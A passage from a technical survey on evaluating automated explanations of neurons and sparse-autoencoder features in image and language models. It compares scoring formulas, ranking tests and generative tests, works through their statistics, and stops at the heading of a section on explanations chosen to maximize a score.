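Only five of the 18 formulas passed both checks on average, and when labels were removed, three of those five missed the 90% mark on the output neurons of a place classifier. Intersection over union, for instance, fell for only 56.8% of those neurons. A strict threshold for calling a neuron active might explain this. If far fewer images count as active than have the label, removing half the labels halves both the intersection and the union, and the ratio barely changes.

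An explanation that says "fish" instead of "goldfish" adds other fish, not random pictures, so the team repeated the second check with more realistic mistakes. On an ImageNet classifier, they replaced each category with the smallest broader group that contains it. Correlation still fell for 99.6% of neurons. Balanced accuracy fell for 64.5%, up from 0% with random labels, and correlation under top-and-random sampling fell for 70.1%, up from 47.5%. The paper calls the two versions "essentially identical". That is a fair description of which formulas pass, but some of the failing formulas did noticeably better on realistic mistakes, and Spearman correlation did worse, falling for 20.6% of neurons compared with 37.4% for random labels.

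### Why rare activation defeats accuracy and AUC

Suppose 50 of 50,000 images show goldfish and a neuron responds to exactly those 50. Removing half the goldfish labels leaves 25 correct ones, and doubling them adds 50 false ones. A perfect explanation would score 1 on every formula in the table below.

| Formula | Half the labels removed | Labels doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.9995 | 0.9990 |
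| Balanced accuracy or AUC | 0.75 | 0.9995 |
| Intersection over union | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 |

After the doubling, the explanation is wrong about half the images it covers. Accuracy hardly changes because it divides the 50 errors by all 50,000 images. Balanced accuracy and AUC hardly change either, because they divide the errors by the 49,950 inactive images. In general, if a share $\gamma$ of the inputs has the label, doubling the labels lowers accuracy by $\gamma$ and balanced accuracy by $\gamma/(2(1-\gamma))$. Both drops shrink toward zero as the label becomes rarer.

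The results on real units fit this account. AUC passed both checks on the bird labels, each of which applies to at least 5% of the images. When the team added labels for GPT-2's output neurons, AUC fell for fewer than half of them.

Detection scores are usually balanced accuracy or AUC, so they have the same weakness. Testing equal numbers of active and inactive passages doesn't fix it, because a small random sample of inactive passages rarely includes one that exposes the error, as with the "2000" neuron.

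Top-and-random sampling fails for the same reason. In this study, each sample had 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 random ones, and added labels show up mostly among the random ones. The chance that at least one of those 25 random inputs has the added label is 93% if the label applies to one input in ten, 22% if it applies to one in 100, and 2.5% if it applies to one in 1,000. In the team's simulations of ideal neurons, the score fell in 92.8%, 22.6% and 2.7% of cases, respectively. For real neurons with rare labels, it fell in closer to 50% of cases. The team probably drew new inputs for each score, which would make the score rise about as often as it fell.

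One remedy is to combine formulas that miss different errors. Balanced accuracy has an inverse version, which averages the share of fitting inputs that are active and the share of non-fitting inputs that are inactive. This version detects added labels but often misses removed ones. The team tried the harmonic mean of the two versions on two image models, and it fell for more than 90% of neurons in both checks. A test with artificially balanced passages would first have to correct for the sampling, because the inverse version depends on how common active inputs really are.

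### Ranking right explanations above wrong ones

The checks show only whether a score moves in the right direction. Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether it separates right explanations from wrong ones by scoring every neuron against every candidate explanation. For the ImageNet classifier, they set aside 5% of the neurons for tuning, which left 950,000 pairs of a neuron and a category name, of which only 950 were correct.

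They then sorted the pairs by score and computed the area under the precision–recall curve. This is roughly what you get by going down the list, noting at each correct pair what share of the pairs so far are correct, and averaging those shares. The area is 1 if every correct pair comes before every incorrect one, and close to 0 if the order is random.

This measure is stricter than picking the best explanation for each neuron, because it also compares scores between neurons. Suppose the right and wrong explanations score 0.9 and 0.6 for one neuron, and 0.5 and 0.2 for another. The right explanation scores higher for each neuron, but the result is only 0.83, because the first neuron's wrong explanation scores higher than the second neuron's right one.

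The table's last column gives the average over ten settings. The column for broader groups covers the ImageNet categories plus 400 units for groups such as "fish".

| Formula | ImageNet categories | With broader groups | GPT-2 small outputs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.877 |
| Intersection over union | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.814 |
| Balanced accuracy | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.798 |
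| AUC | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.765 |
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.98 | 0.672 |
| Correlation, top-and-random sampling | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.661 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.085 |

How well a formula does depends heavily on the wrong candidates. Recall is almost perfect when the alternative to "goldfish" is another category, such as a kind of car. It drops to 0.08 when "fish" is among the candidates, because every goldfish is also a fish. Balanced accuracy fails the check with added labels but does well on GPT-2's outputs, because the wrong candidates there are other tokens, none of them a broader version of the right one. A good ranking result is therefore weak evidence that a score can detect an explanation that is slightly too broad.

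The source of the labels matters too. With broader groups included, correlation scored 0.94 with the true labels and 0.70 with labels guessed by SigLIP, the image-and-text model. An automated score needs a model to make such guesses, so even the best formula can rank explanations badly if the model guesses poorly. Correlation's lowest result, 0.47, came from the bird probes. This may be due more to the probes, whose outputs often didn't match their labels, than to correlation itself.

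Cosine similarity came a close second, with an average of 0.867. It is the same as correlation except that it doesn't subtract the averages first, which is a serious flaw. When the team added 1 to all the activations of the bird neurons, cosine similarity's result fell from 0.90 to 0.04, while correlation's didn't change. A constant shift like this doesn't affect how the network functions, since the next layer can cancel it out.

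### Correlation and the strongest activations

Correlation succeeds here even though, as shown earlier, it can give a near-perfect score to a description of only the strongest activations. The two findings are compatible because the check never removes labels specifically from weak activations. It removes them at random, so strong and weak activations lose the same share of their labels.

The earlier worked example shows the difference. Its unit has an activation of 10 on ten tokens, 1 on 100 tokens and 0 on 890. An explanation that labels all 110 active tokens has a correlation of 0.55. Removing a random half of the labels leaves about five strong tokens and 50 weak ones labeled, and the correlation drops to 0.38, so this unit would pass the check. But removing 55 labels from weak tokens alone raises the correlation slightly, to 0.57, and removing all 100 weak labels raises it to 0.96.

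Intersection over union has the same problem, because someone has to choose the threshold above which a unit counts as active. If any activation above zero counts, the explanation that covers all 110 tokens scores 1 and the one that covers only the peaks scores 0.09. If the threshold is 5, the scores swap.

The ranking test can't reveal this weakness either. An image classifier's goldfish neuron should be strongly active on goldfish, and its weak activations mostly reflect the classifier's uncertainty about other images. The label describes the strong activations, so a formula that gives them extra weight has an advantage. But a hidden feature's weak activations may have a second meaning, in which case the same extra weight hides part of what the feature does.

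### Why Spearman correlation did so badly

Much of Spearman correlation's poor result (0.085) comes from the kind of unit in the test, so it is weaker evidence against using the method on other kinds of unit. A classifier's output neuron is rarely exactly zero, so Spearman correlation ranks all the images, most of which are unrelated to the neuron's category. Even if goldfish images take all the top places for a goldfish neuron, the correlation can't exceed $\sqrt{3\gamma(1-\gamma)}$, where $\gamma$ is the fraction of images in the category. This limit is 0.055 for a category that covers one image in 1,000. If equally common shark images are at the 99th percentile on average, the explanation "sharks" scores 0.054, because ranks discard the large gap in activation between goldfish and shark images.

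Oikarinen and colleagues report that, with labels on one input in 1,000, removing half of the labels lowered Pearson correlation every time but Spearman correlation only 22.7% of the time. The simulated neurons in these checks were exactly 0 or 1, and for such neurons the two correlations are equal if tied values share a rank, as they do in the usual definition of Spearman correlation. The calculation apparently put tied values in an arbitrary order instead, which adds noise. An SAE feature is exactly zero on most inputs, and if those zeros share one rank, the irrelevant inputs add no such noise. The result is therefore a good reason to avoid rank correlation for units that are never quite zero, but it is little evidence against using it for SAE features scored with shared ranks.

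### Functions written by hand

Oikarinen and colleagues tested formulas. Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) also tested the scorer in *FIND*, though with a simpler task. They built more than 2,000 functions with known rules, mainly to see whether language models could describe them. To grade the descriptions automatically, they first had to check whether a model could recognize a correct one.

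Some of the functions imitate neurons. In these, Vicuna-13B, an open language model, receives a word and an instruction to answer 1 if the word is related to a concept, such as road transport, and 0 otherwise. The function outputs the probability that Vicuna assigns to 1. Other functions map one thing to another, such as a country to its capital, or change the letters of a word.

The scorer reads a description and picks which of three examples fits it. One example comes from the function and two come from other functions of the same type, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.33. The table shows the accuracy of several scorers when given the true description, where a perfect scorer would get 1.

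| Scorer | Letter-changing functions | Concept functions | Mapping functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Vicuna-13B after extra training | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Without special training, Vicuna would have scored a true description little better than chance. GPT-4 made few mistakes in 2023, and people recruited online reached about 0.97 on samples of the concept and mapping functions. The specially trained Vicuna did best, but its training data came from the true descriptions of these same functions, so its result probably overstates its accuracy. Still, it agreed closely with people on descriptions that GPT-4 wrote, with rank correlations of about 0.9.

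The test was much worse at rejecting descriptions with small errors than at accepting true ones. Some mapping functions have an exception, such as returning "undefined" for countries in South America. The describing models almost always missed the exception, yet their descriptions of these functions scored slightly higher than their descriptions of functions without one. Only two of the ten test items covered the exception. Even on those two, a scorer given the description "maps countries to capitals" could probably pick "Peru: undefined" over an example about gemstones, because Peru is a country.

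Schwettmann and colleagues found that GPT-4's descriptions of letter-changing functions scored 0.82, but the code it wrote for those functions had a success rate of only 0.23 when they compared its outputs with the real ones. Some of that gap could be due to bad programming, but they also attribute it to the description test being more forgiving. Comparing descriptions directly didn't help, because GPT-4 judged "transportation" and "road transportation" to be descriptions of the same function.

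The functions didn't always follow their rules. On average, the concept functions gave 0.85 for related words and 0.08 for unrelated ones, but the hiking function gave only 0.38 for words about hiking. The road transport function gave sensible values of 0.98 for "car" and 0.13 for "train", but its 0.41 for "bicycle" is hard to call right or wrong. So even with a written rule, the "true" description partly reflects what the function was meant to do, which can differ from what it does.

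### Features planted in data and known neurons in language models

Newer work with planted features mostly tests SAEs. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generate large synthetic datasets in which, as with concepts in language, some features tend to occur together and some are special cases of others. They call this a lower-bound test because an SAE design that fails on such orderly data is unlikely to work on a real language model. Korznikov and colleagues tested four designs on the benchmark and again found that an SAE could reconstruct the data well but recover the planted features poorly.

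*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same data to test the benchmarks. It includes 35 trained SAEs, a perfect "oracle" built from the true features, and several SAEs with random or scrambled weights. A useful benchmark should rank the oracle above the random and scrambled SAEs. This design would suit explanation scores well because it supplies a right answer and several known kinds of wrong answer, but someone would have to plant features that correspond to something in text.

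A few neurons in real language models come close to having a known meaning. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) studies a weight-sparse transformer, a language model in which most connections are zero, so neurons tend to have simpler roles. The paper's automated search found two neurons that earlier researchers had already identified. For a larger set of neurons, a language model wrote an explanation of each neuron, then wrote prompts that should or should not activate it. The explanations predicted activations correctly 75% of the time on average and beat chance for 12 of 14 neurons. Finding two known neurons is encouraging for the search method, but two are far too few to show whether a score can tell right explanations from wrong ones.

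### From known units to unknown ones

Some of these results transfer to hidden features better than others. The argument about rare activation is arithmetic, so it holds for any unit, in text or images, whatever the unit means. A formula whose score barely changes when half of an explanation's coverage is false will have the same problem on an SAE feature. Oikarinen and colleagues are therefore confident about their two checks, though they treat passing them as necessary but not sufficient. They are more cautious about the ranking test because output neurons may differ systematically from hidden ones.

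The ranking test always includes the right explanation among the candidates, but for a hidden feature, the explainer might write ten explanations that are all wrong, and the one with the highest score would still be wrong. A feature with several unrelated meanings may have no correct short explanation. In both cases, researchers need to know whether a score of, say, 0.7 is high enough to trust the explanation, which a ranking test can't show.

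Neither study tested the whole scoring procedure. Oikarinen and colleagues used labels where an automated score would use a language model's predictions, and Schwettmann and colleagues had their scorers judge isolated examples, not passages of text sampled by activation. A closer test would define a unit by a rule on ordinary text, such as activating on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", and then run the complete procedure on the true explanation, on "the word stop" and on "stop after don't". OpenAI's 2023 study already included 19 synthetic neuron puzzles, by Schwettmann and colleagues' count. Even a much larger set would test only units whose rules are simple enough to write down, and therefore to explain, and nobody knows how many hidden features are that simple.

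## Does the feature respond to new text that fits its explanation?

Most hidden neurons and features have no known meaning to check an explanation against, but researchers can use the explanation to predict what new text will activate them. If the explanation is that a feature responds to words for round shapes, a new sentence about a coin or a full moon should activate it. In a generative test, a language model writes such sentences from the explanation, and researchers run them through the network to see whether the feature responds.

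### How the test works

The language model that writes the text, called the generator, gets the explanation and no other information about the unit. It writes one set of inputs that fit the explanation and usually a second set that don't, though some researchers take the second set from ordinary text. Researchers run both sets through the network, record the unit's activation on each input (often the highest activation on any token), and compare the two sets.

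In a detection test, researchers choose passages by how strongly they activate the unit, and a scorer uses the explanation to guess which passages activate it. A generative test uses new passages written to fit the explanation and measures whether the unit activates on them, so no scorer has to predict anything. The clues that Chen found in cropped and marked passages can't arise either, because nobody uses the unit's activations to build the test.

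The test mostly measures precision, the share of inputs fitting the explanation that activate the unit. For example, one neuron activates only on "2000" but has the explanation "year 2000 and 2001". About half of the generated sentences will contain "2001" and fail to activate the neuron, which makes the error obvious, whereas a handful of random passages would almost never reveal it.

### SASC and units with known descriptions

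Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models*, built this test into SASC (short for Summarize and Score). SASC feeds three-word phrases from a text collection to a unit, has GPT-3 write five candidate explanations from the phrases with the strongest responses, and then has GPT-3 write 20 sentences per candidate, half of them related to it. The score is the difference between the unit's average responses to the two halves:

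$$\text{score}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[f(\text{Text}^+)]-\mathbb{E}[f(\text{Text}^-)]}{\sigma_f}$$

Here $f$ is the unit's response, $\text{Text}^+$ is the related text, $\text{Text}^-$ is the unrelated text, and $\sigma_f$ is the standard deviation of the unit's responses to the text collection. A score of 1 means related text raises the average response by one standard deviation. SASC keeps the candidate with the highest score.

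To test whether this picks the right explanation, the team made 54 artificial units with known descriptions, such as "related to math". Each unit responded more strongly to text closer in meaning to its description, as measured by an embedding model. SASC's explanation matched the true description for 88% of the units, compared with 75% without the scoring step. The scoring step also helped when the phrases came from an unrelated collection (67% with it, 54% without) and when the team added noise to the responses (68% with it, 46% without). Higher-scoring explanations were more often correct.

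This is good evidence that the score helps choose among candidates, but the units were easy cases. Each responds to anything close to its topic, which is what a generator writes when given that topic. A feature that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't" would be a harder case.

Scores are also hard to compare across neurons because they are measured in standard deviations of each neuron's activation. Suppose a neuron's activation is 10 on a share $p$ of inputs and 0 on the rest. The standard deviation is then $10\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so a perfect explanation scores $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. That is about 10 for a neuron active on one input in 100, and about 100 for a neuron active on one in 10,000. An explanation of the rarer neuron that is wrong about half the inputs it covers would score about 50, five times as much as a perfect explanation of the other neuron.

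### Versions for images

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) used a similar test to judge MAIA, an agent for explaining image neurons. The researchers compared descriptions of the same neuron from MAIA, an older method called MILAN, and human experts. For each description, GPT-4 wrote prompts for seven images that should activate the neuron and seven that should not. For the description "intricate masks", the prompts included a Venetian mask and a red bus. A separate copy of GPT-4 then chose, from all 42 prompts, the seven that best fitted each description and the seven that fitted it worst. The researchers used an image generator to turn the chosen prompts into pictures and measured the neuron's activation on them.

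MAIA's descriptions led to higher activations than MILAN's in all three networks, and often did as well as the experts'. Rott Shaham and colleagues point out that the procedure mainly compares methods of describing neurons, because it depends on at least one of them producing relevant prompts. If all three descriptions miss what the neuron responds to, none of the 42 images is likely to activate it strongly, but one description will still score highest.

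*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) uses an image generator to make pictures from the explanation, then compares the neuron's activations on them with its activations on a fixed set of natural images. The score is either the difference in average activation, in standard deviations of the natural set, or the probability that a generated image activates the neuron more strongly than a natural one (the AUC). The team tested the method on 50 output neurons from each of four image classifiers. For these neurons, the correct explanation is the category name. The correct names had average AUCs of 0.98 or 0.99, and randomly chosen names had averages between 0.44 and 0.49.

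The test easily separates a right explanation from an unrelated one, but a poor explanation can also get a high AUC. On hidden neurons in ResNet-50, explanations from CLIP-Dissect and INVERT had average AUCs of 0.95 and 0.96. *Beyond Top Activations*, which used human labels and the whole activation range, estimated average correlations of only 0.15 and 0.13 for the same two methods on ResNet-50 and another network. The two studies differ in other ways too, but part of the gap may arise because AUC can stay high despite many false positives when a concept is rare. If 50 of 50,000 images show the concept, an AUC of 0.95 still means that about 2,500 other images rank above an average image of the concept.

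Researchers still use CoSy and MAIA. *LINE* (2026), which proposes a new way to explain image neurons, uses CoSy as a benchmark. In *AnyBottle* (2026), a MAIA agent labels units by generating and editing images for up to 25 rounds before it must answer. Because those labels are based partly on generated images, a later test on generated images would be less independent than one on natural images.

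### An audit of explanations that scored at least 0.8

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, by Huang, Geiger and colleagues, provides the most direct comparison between a generative test and a simulation score. They counted about 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8 in OpenAI's 2023 study and randomly sampled 300 of them.

To measure precision, the team had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each explanation and put each one in a sentence, then checked whether the neuron activated on the word or phrase. To measure recall, they searched a large text collection for tokens that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether these fit the explanation. Only the precision test is generative, because measuring recall requires natural text to find what the explanation leaves out.

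The explanations averaged 0.64 precision and 0.50 recall. Their F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged 0.56, compared with 0.00 when the team paired explanations with random neurons. The explanations therefore carry a lot of information about their neurons, but a typical one is wrong for about a third of the inputs it covers and misses half of the inputs that activate the neuron.

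The audit counted a neuron as active whenever its activation was above zero. The precision of 0.64 is therefore lenient, because even a barely active neuron counts as a success, and a stricter threshold could only lower it. The same threshold makes the recall figure harsh, because the explanation has to cover weak activations that OpenAI never claimed to explain. This makes the precision figure the more damaging of the two.

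Many of the errors were systematic. The neuron that GPT-4 had explained as "days of the week" also activated on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and tended not to activate on days of the week without "on" before them. Explanations about spelling and other aspects of a word's form had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for other explanations. In most of the recall errors, the neuron responded to something coherent but unrelated to its explanation.

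Huang and colleagues also tested whether combining neurons would help. They trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of several neurons' activations, to detect the concept in each explanation. The F1 score rose to 0.73 with 16 neurons that had similar explanations, but it was 0.69 with 16 random neurons, so most of the success came from training the probe rather than from the explanations.

### What the correlation of −0.1 means

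Among the 300 neurons, the F1 score had a correlation of −0.1 with the original simulation score. This sounds as if the simulation score were worthless, but the sample includes only neurons that scored at least 0.8, and cutting off most of a scale weakens any correlation along it. If the correlation across all neurons is $\rho$, and the scores in the sample vary only $u$ times as much as scores in general, the expected correlation in the sample is:

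$$r=\frac{\rho u}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2+\rho^2u^2}}$$

If the correlation across all neurons were 0.6, the correlation within a sample with a fifth of the usual spread would be only 0.15. The formula assumes that the relationship is equally strong at every level, which may not be true here. Each simulation score also came from only ten short excerpts, so much of the difference between scores of 0.82 and 0.92 could be noise.

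With 300 neurons, the 95% confidence interval around −0.1 runs from about −0.21 to 0.01. This excludes 0.15, so the narrow range may not fully explain the result. The audit is good evidence against choosing one explanation over another because it scored 0.92 rather than 0.82. It can't show whether an explanation that scores 0.9 is better than one that scores 0.3, because it included no neurons that scored 0.3.

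### Swapping activations between prompts

The other half of the audit tested whether neurons play a part in the model's use of a concept. GPT-2 XL correctly completes the prompt "The capital of Canada is". Huang and colleagues ran prompts like this one but replaced the activations of selected neurons with their activations on the same prompt about another country. If those neurons encode the country, the model should now name the other country's capital. The score is the share of 256 prompt pairs in which the answer changes as expected.

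They did this for common concepts such as numbers, verbs and locations, which cover 27% of all explanations, and used two tasks per concept. For each task, they ranked the neurons in three ways: by the GPT-4 scores of explanations that mention the concept, by how well the neurons' activations matched the concept's tokens, and at random. They then swapped the activations of larger and larger shares of the neurons, starting from the top of each ranking.

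Neurons chosen by their explanations changed the answers about as often as randomly chosen ones, except for numbers, where the explanations did better than random choice but far worse than the activation data. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons whose activations best matched the concept accounted for 80% of the effect, so activations could identify the neurons that mattered. However, the activation ranking had an advantage because it used the tokens in the test prompts.

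The null result reflects the neurons as well as the explanations. The team found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer, so even a perfect description of one neuron would have failed this test. OpenAI's explanations also describe only what activates a neuron, not how it affects the answer, which is what the test measures. The result still matters to anyone who wants to edit a model by using explanations to choose neurons, because in these tasks a random choice would mostly have worked as well.

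### Five sentences against five

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) use a short version of the generative test alongside a test of a feature's effect on the output. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five neutral ones. For each sentence, they take the feature's highest activation on any token. The explanation passes if the average of these values is higher for the first five sentences than for the neutral five.

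They ran this test on Neuronpedia's explanations of 1,080 SAE features from three models, and only 46% passed (confidence interval 43% to 49%). When they wrote new explanations by the same method, 48% passed.

This result is poor even though the test is lenient. One strong activation among the five sentences is enough to raise the average, so an explanation with a precision of 0.2 can pass. If the neutral sentences don't activate a feature, its explanation fails only when none of the five sentences activates it either.

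Explanations of ordinary neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct passed 85.6% of the time, but this figure isn't comparable to the one for SAE features. A neuron's activation is almost never exactly zero, so its averages on the two sets of text almost always differ, and an irrelevant explanation passes about half the time. An SAE feature is usually zero on both sets when the explanation is irrelevant, so the averages tie, which counts as a failure. For one group of GPT-2 features, explanations written instead from the output tokens that a feature promotes passed only 6% of the time, which would be nearly impossible if irrelevant explanations passed half the time.

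One set of explanations for the Llama neurons came from a process that wrote several candidates per neuron and kept the one with the highest simulation score. These explanations passed 89.8% of the time, 4.2 percentage points more often than the ordinary ones, and failed over a quarter less often. Choosing by simulation score seems to help a little on new text, though some of the gain may come from other differences between the two processes, including the explainer.

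### Clarity and responsiveness

The framework called FADE, by Puri and colleagues, pairs a generative test with tests on natural text. Its generative measure is called clarity. The generator writes only the text that fits the explanation, and the comparison passages come at random from natural text. The reason is that a model told to avoid a concept may write oddly or mention it anyway, much as people told not to think of pink elephants do. Singh and colleagues had suggested the same change in a footnote. Clarity is:

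$$\text{clarity}=\left|2\,P(a_c>a_n)-1\right|$$

Here $P(a_c>a_n)$ is the probability that a generated text activates the unit more strongly than a natural passage does, with ties counting as half. The published formula counts a tie as a loss. Taken literally, it would give a score of 1 to an explanation whose sentences never activate the feature, if natural passages never activate it either, so the software presumably treats ties differently. Because of the absolute value, a neuron that becomes less active when the concept appears can also score 1.

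For a sparse feature, clarity is roughly precision on generated text. Suppose the feature activates on none of the natural passages and on a share $s$ of the generated texts. The probability is then $s+(1-s)/2$, so clarity is exactly $s$.

Responsiveness applies the same formula to the rated natural passages that purity uses. It measures how well the unit's activation separates passages with the concept from those without it. The table gives averages for samples of 1,000 neurons or features from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. Some explanations came from Neuronpedia and others from the FADE team's explainer.

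| Units | Explanations | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | FADE team | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| SAE with 16,000 features | FADE team | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| SAE with 65,000 features | FADE team | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| SAE with 16,000 features | Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| SAE with 65,000 features | Neuronpedia | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

With the FADE team's explanations, features of the smaller SAE did better than neurons on natural text and worse on generated text. For the larger SAE with Neuronpedia's explanations, a clarity of 0.29 suggests that only about three in ten generated texts activated the feature. Puri and colleagues found a group of SAE features with low clarity but moderate to high responsiveness and purity. Their example is a feature explained as "belt" that responds to having something "under someone's belt". A generator given the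 word "belt" writes about clothing, which doesn't activate the feature. The problem didn't show up in the natural passages, probably because researchers choose many of them for their high activations and few passages about actual belts are included.

This is the clearest sign that the same explanations can do well on the older scores and badly on generated text. The larger SAE's features probably have narrower meanings, so a general phrase is more likely to cover text that doesn't activate them.

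Among 1,000 neurons from one layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the 10% with the highest simulation scores were also only slightly better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity. However, the neurons' explanations had already been selected for high simulation scores, so the range of scores may again have been too narrow to show much of a relationship.

### What a generator leaves out

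The main weakness of generated text is that it can't show what an explanation omits. The explanation "dog" for the imaginary pets neuron would get a perfect result, because every generated sentence would be about a dog and activate the neuron, and none would be about a cat. Testing only on generated text therefore favors narrow explanations, just as rating the strongest examples favors broad ones. This may partly explain why MAIA's descriptions did well on generated images but came fourth of five in *Beyond Top Activations*, where the researchers thought the descriptions were too specific.

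Even an explanation that is too broad can score well if the generator writes mostly about typical cases. A language model asked for ten sentences about animals might write eight about dogs and cats and two about bears. The explanation "animal" would then get a precision of 0.8 for a neuron that responds only to pets, even though the explanation is wrong about most kinds of animal. In their prompt, Gur-Arieh and colleagues tell Gemini to write literal examples that it is confident will activate the feature and not to worry about covering every group, which encourages typical examples. Their test therefore checks whether an explanation is right about typical cases, but gives little information about exactly which cases activate the feature.

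The test can also miss that a feature responds to only one language. Puri and colleagues warn that a language model may treat a feature for a concept in English as a feature for the concept in general. If the generator writes only in English, every sentence activates the feature, and the test supports an explanation that is wrong for all other languages.

Most of these gaps are easy to narrow. A prompt can ask for unusual cases, several languages and different contexts, and the generator can write more phrases. With 20 phrases per explanation, as in the audit, an estimate of a true precision of 0.64 has a standard error of about 0.11, so the result for a single explanation is imprecise even when the average over 300 explanations is not. These changes won't reveal that a feature explained as "dog" also responds to cats, because no prompt based on "dog" will produce examples about cats.

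### Unnatural text and misread explanations

Generated text may also be unlike the text a network normally processes. Sentences written to illustrate a concept tend to be short and to name it outright. If a feature depends on a hint from several paragraphs earlier, these sentences may not activate it, and a good explanation could fail the test.

Kopf and colleagues compared how output neurons responded to generated and natural pictures of the same 50 categories. The generated pictures activated the neurons slightly more, but the two ranges of activation overlapped heavily. This suggests that generated pictures are a reasonable substitute for natural ones when the category is an object such as a coffee mug, but it is weaker evidence for hidden neurons that respond to textures or parts of objects.

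The evidence for text is more indirect. In a study by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, six graduate students judged explanations of 100 features, and they ranked three explanation methods in the same order as the generative test did. This supports using the test to compare methods, but it doesn't show that individual features respond to generated sentences as they do to natural ones.

In the same study, researchers used generated prompts to try to activate 1,850 features that Neuronpedia listed as dead, meaning that no text in its sample had activated them. They succeeded with 62% of the features from one part of the model and 9% of those from another. For 73% of the revived features, the successful prompt was a single token after the model's usual start marker, while full sentences worked for only 12%. Generated prompts can therefore activate features that a text sample doesn't, but activation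 on an isolated token may reveal little about what a feature does in ordinary text.

A generator can also write text that doesn't fit the explanation. Huang and colleagues read their generated sentences and found over 95% valid. Most of the mistakes involved spelling, because GPT-3.5 processes text as tokens rather than letters. The team checked those cases with a short program and also removed ambiguous sentences.

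Image generators have more trouble producing inputs that fit an explanation. MILAN's explanations had average AUCs of 0.44 to 0.65, and some, such as "white areas" and "similar patterns", are hard to draw. Kopf and colleagues answer that an explanation should be understandable. That is fair for "similar patterns", but people easily understand "white areas", so a low score for it may reflect the image generator's limits more than the explanation's quality.

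### Adding natural text and near misses

The best way to handle narrow explanations is to pair the generative test with natural text from the unit's whole activation range, as the audit and FADE both do. Comparing the two results also helps identify what is wrong. The explanation "belt" fails on generated text but does well on natural text, which suggests that it is too broad. In an example from FADE, the explanation captures a feature's main concept, but purity is low because the feature also responds to other things. *Semantic Regexes* has since adopted FADE's generative and natural-text measures.

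Pairing brings back some of the problems of ordinary scoring, because a language model has to rate the natural passages. In FADE's comparison, GPT-4o mini's ratings matched those of the larger GPT-4o for 93% of the passages that GPT-4o rated as lacking the concept and 79% of those it rated as clearly expressing it. The ratings matched for only 45% of the passages that GPT-4o rated as partly expressing it, which is a good reason to discard those passages, as FADE does.

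Comparison text about something completely different, as in the test with five sentences against five, can't show whether the unit also responds to related text that the explanation doesn't cover. One neuron in the audit had the explanation "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". Huang and colleagues wrote pairs of sentences that differed in only one adjective, such as a "negligible" or a "drastic" impact on the economy, and the neuron responded about equally to both. The explanation would have passed a test that used neutral sentences about an unrelated topic for comparison. The team read through 100 explanations with recall errors and found that at least six had this problem with opposites.

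## What happens when explanations are optimized for the score?

Researchers can use a score to produce explanations as well as to grade them. They can write several explanations of a unit and keep the one that scores highest, revise an explanation until its score rises, train an explainer on scores, or change the unit itself so that it is easier to explain. All four usually raise the score, but they make explanations more accurate only to the extent that the score measures accuracy. *NeuronScope* defines the target explanation for a group of passages as the text with the highest possible score on them, a definition that does not allow for a high-scoring explanation that is wrong.

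### Choosing the best of several

Suppose an explainer writes ten explanations of one unit, and their scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.10. The highest of ten random draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will look about 0.154 better than a typical candidate. Part of that lead is luck, because some explanations happen to suit the passages in the test. If $R$ is the share of the variance between candidates that comes from real differences in quality, the expected real gain is:

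$$\text{real gain}=R\,e_k\,\sigma_X$$

Here $\sigma_X$ is the standard deviation of the candidates' scores, and $e_k$ is the expected highest value among $k$ draws from a standard normal distribution. If $R$ is 0.5, the real gain is 0.077, which is half of the winner's lead. The other half will disappear, on average, when researchers score the winner again on fresh passages.

Writing more candidates increases the gain slowly, since $e_k$ is 1.97 for 25 candidates and 2.25 for 50. With normal errors, the share of the gain that is real stays at $R$ for any number of candidates. If a few explanations get very large errors, that share shrinks as the pool grows, because the top score is more often due to a large error. The reliability figures from van der Ben and colleagues don't give $R$, because they compare different features, not several explanations of one feature.

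Rescoring the chosen explanation on fresh passages removes the effect of luck but not the scorer's consistent bias. Suppose that 40% of the variance in candidates' scores comes from real quality, 30% from wording that happens to suit the scorer, and 30% from luck, with the three independent of one another. The best of ten candidates then scores 1.54 standard deviations above average. On fresh passages with the same scorer, its lead falls to 1.08, but only 0.62 of that reflects real quality. Detecting this gap requires a scorer with different biases or a test that uses no scorer.

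### Ranked and distilled explanations

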